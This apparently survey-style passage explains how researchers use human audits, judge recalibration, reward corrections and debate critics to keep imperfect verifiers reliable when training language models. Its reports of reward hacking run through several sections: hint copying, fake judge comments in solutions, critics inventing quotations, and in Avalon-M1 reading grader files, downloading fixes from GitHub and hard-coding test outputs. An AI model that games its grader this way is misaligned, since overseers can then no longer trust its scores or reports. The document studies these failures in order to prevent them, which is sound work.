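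A quarter of the audits worked almost as well as all of them, but a quarter could still be a lot of human work. If each of the 20 rounds produced 1,000 accepted answers, the team would need up to 5,000 audits. In this experiment a program could label every answer perfectly, and there was one obvious way to cheat, which the model had already learned. A model that discovers many rare tricks would be harder to correct, because a random audit might not include any of them.

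Auditing only some of the answers also means that the main theorem doesn't apply to the experiment, because the theorem assumes that the audits catch every accepted error. Moya and colleagues show that partial audits can still work if the errors they find push the model in roughly the right direction. The team has to weight each error by the inverse of the probability that its answer is checked. If people check only 1% of the answers, each error they find counts 100 times, and a single update could easily go the wrong way.

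The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects correct answers. If it rejects some, the model may stop giving those answers, so total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer. Mistakes by human reviewers would also weaken the correction, especially if reviewers missed the same errors as the verifier.

### Auditing again during training

A team can also keep auditing and use the results to improve the judge, instead of changing the training update. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, where they trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the way other language models learn. True labels for this task are very expensive because testing a single proposal means training a language model from scratch, which can take about 45 GPU-hours. They estimate that testing every proposal in a typical training run would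 cost over $16 million.

They therefore used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as a judge to predict how much each proposal would help. The judge's prompt initially contained the results of 100 real experiments. After steps 16, 40 and 64 of a 96-step training run, the researchers tested the current model's proposals that the judge rated highest and added the results to the prompt. These three rounds of testing took another 100 experiments in total.

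A comparison run used a judge that kept the original 100 results throughout. Its predictions stayed reasonably accurate at first, but after step 64 they became far too high. By step 96, the average gap between predicted and real reward had reached about 2.0 on a scale from −6 to 6. With recalibration, the gap was 0.85, and it fell to 0.17 by step 128, after a fourth recalibration.

The unchanged judge also became worse at ranking proposals. When two proposals for the same task had different results, it initially picked the better one 72% of the time. By step 128 this fell to 37%, worse than guessing, so its rewards trained the model to prefer worse proposals. The recalibrated judge was still right 61% of the time.

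For example, the original judge predicted that one proposed change to the training of a model called NanoChat would improve it, with a reward between 0.7 and 1.25. The actual reward was −1.46. Without recalibration, the share of NanoChat proposals that used this kind of change rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. With recalibration, the judge received the bad result and the share fell to 8%.

The choice of proposals to test also affected the outcome. The next table shows the average real improvement from the trained model's proposals under three ways of using 200 experiments. Improvements are in thousandths of a bit per byte, where bits per byte measure how well a language model predicts text.

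| Experiments available to the judge | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| 100 before training, 100 on top-rated proposals during it | 17.1 |
| 200 before training | 14.8 |
| 100 before training, 100 on random proposals during it | 10.8 |

Lin and colleagues explain that top-rated proposals include the overestimates that training is about to reinforce, while a random selection can miss them. Oddly, random tests during training did worse than the same number of tests beforehand, so part of the difference may be chance.

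A team that also wants a valid estimate of the model's average quality has to set aside some random audits. With 200 audits, it could use 150 on the highest-rated answers and 50 on a random sample. For a model that gets half of its answers right, the random sample alone would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in quality but not a gradual decline.

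### Adjusting rewards for known error rates

A cheaper approach uses audits only to estimate the verifier's error rates and then adjusts the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two such adjustments. The *backward correction* applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to every verdict:

$$\hat R=\frac{R+q_0-1}{J},$$

where $R$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, and $q_0$ is the specificity.

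With the example judge, a pass earns (1 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 1.17 and a rejection earns −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5. A correct answer passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. A wrong answer passes 30% of the time, so its average reward is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. These averages equal the rewards that a perfect judge would give.

Replacing the rewards with corrected values has no effect in GRPO, because the method subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore give the same result as rewards of 1.17 and −0.5. To avoid this, the researchers use the corrected values directly, without standardising them.

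The backward correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable when J is small. The *forward correction* avoids this and needs only the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 0.9, it gives every accepted answer a weight of 0.1 and every rejected answer a weight of −0.9. These weights average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for correct answers and 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6 for wrong answers, so training works by making wrong answers less likely.

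A team can keep updating its estimate of the verifier's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, during training. The researchers sent a random sample of the answers rejected by the rule-based verifier to a small language model, which decided whether each rejection was a mistake. For example, suppose the verifier accepts 880 answers and rejects 1,000. If the small model overturns 12 of 100 randomly chosen rejections, an estimated 120 of the 1,000 rejected answers were correct. If all 880 accepted answers are also correct, there are 1,000 correct answers in total, and the sensitivity is 880 / 1,000, or 0.88. The small model's mistakes carry over into this estimate.

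In tests on mathematics, mostly with models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, training with either correction worked better than training on the uncorrected rewards and almost as well as training on perfect ones. The underlying theory assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. The corrections also helped in some tests where this was false, but they can't remove the incentive to copy the hint in Moya and colleagues' digit task, because copied and correct answers both pass and so receive the same corrected reward. Adjusting for error rates is therefore a reasonable remedy when a verifier rejects correct answers over their format, but much less so when a model can learn to fool the verifier.

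### Adding a critic

The judge may also stay accurate for longer if another model points out mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on a judge's verdicts. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. The judge read the solution and the critique and gave eight verdicts. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

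The researchers used the problems' known answers to measure accuracy but not to train either version. They trained a third version directly on those answers to show what might be possible with an accurate verifier.

| Source of rewards | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with the critic, whereas it fell with the judge alone. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which determines how many audits a judge can save, also lasted much longer with a critic.

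With the judge alone, the solver learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A critic can learn to fool the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques kept growing until the critic won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this by default. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented it but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge but made no difference with the standard one.

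Teams that use debate still need audits, because without an answer key they can't tell from the rewards whether the judge is still accurate. Periodic audits can show when to stop training. With 200 random audits of each of two versions of the model, a team has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 73% to 60%. Detecting the two-point difference between the two peaks in the table would take about 7,000 audits of each version. The experiments covered only mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite mistake, so debate may help less with advice or essays.

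### How three systems use audits

Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025), in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, describe software for sorting public comments on projects that need an environmental review. It changes only the prompts, not the language model itself. One prompt produces an output, such as a summary of a letter, and another makes the model rate that output. When an expert rates the same output, the software calculates

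$$(\text{expert's rating}-\text{model's rating})^2$$

and uses rating prompts with a low average disagreement more often. A few expert ratings can then influence many automatic ones, which in turn determine which prompts the software uses to write summaries. Experts can review each batch of letters before the next one begins, so their feedback follows the current prompts.

The design is sensible, but the published tests don't show whether the experts' feedback helps, because the system ran without any expert ratings. The tests compared its output with earlier human work on 1,616 letters. About 74% of the sentences it quoted were also in the passages that experts had selected, but it found only 23% of the experts' sentences. The software also keeps whichever version of an output it rates highest, so it is likely to select outputs that it overrates, and experts would need to check those in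 particular.

In *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL*, Kolekar, Genc and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant for Amazon's advertising customers. A jury of two language models from different companies provided most of the feedback on the quality of its answers. The team compared the jury with people on 200 of the assistant's *trajectories*, which are complete records of its reasoning, tool use and answers. The rank correlation was 0.78, just above the 0.75 the team required for release. With 200 trajectories, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.83, so the true correlation could be below 0.75.

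The largest improvement was in giving useful advice without revealing confidential information. An assistant can avoid leaks by being vague, and a jury might reward that, so the team had experts score leaks and usefulness separately in the trained model's answers to a different set of prompts.

| Experts' findings | Before training on the jury's rewards | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks, ordinary prompts | 11.8% | 2.9% |
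| Leaks, prompts designed to cause them | 22.9% | 6.8% |
| Informative and actionable answers | 86.2% | 85.7% |

This audit is better evidence than the correlation of 0.78 because it examined what the model did after training and tested the most likely way to exploit the jury. But it covers only one of the eight skills in the main experiment. For the other seven, the reported gains depend on scores from a separate language model that wasn't used in training.

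In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe audits during training in unusual detail. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 *environments*, each with its own tasks and automatic grading. Every one to three days, the researchers examined the logs of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Programs searched for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files, and for many sessions with identical scores. The researchers also reconstructed what the model did in the three highest-scoring sessions from each environment, and confirmed each finding in the original logs.

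Over the whole run, 305 fixes were made to 114 environments. In 60 environments, the feedback or an error message had revealed some form of the reference answer. In others, the model could find the solution in a project's version history. It also found answers that scored well without solving the task. In one environment, the task was to build a WebAssembly interpreter, and a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score.

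Zarov and colleagues switched to grading with Youden's J for tasks that involve telling valid inputs from invalid ones. One environment had multiplied the pass rates on valid and invalid inputs, so deciding by coin toss earned 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of the available points. Youden's J adds the two rates and subtracts 1, so a coin toss earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, as does giving the same verdict every time.

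Fixing a verifier can be an efficient use of an audit, because one fix changes the grade of every later answer that uses the same trick. But the model often found another trick. After the researchers removed solutions from the version history of one set of coding tasks, the model downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead in 24 of the next 66 sessions they audited. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In another environment, the model stored the right outputs for known test programs in a table. The grader renamed variables and changed the spacing to prevent this, but the table lookup ignored both changes and still matched all 518 altered programs. The researchers concluded that only newly generated test programs would solve the problem completely.

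Zarov and colleagues did not train a second model without the fixes, so we can't tell how much the audits improved the final model. We also can't tell from their findings how often the model used tricks that nobody noticed, because the highest-scoring sessions are a good place to look for loopholes but are not a random sample.
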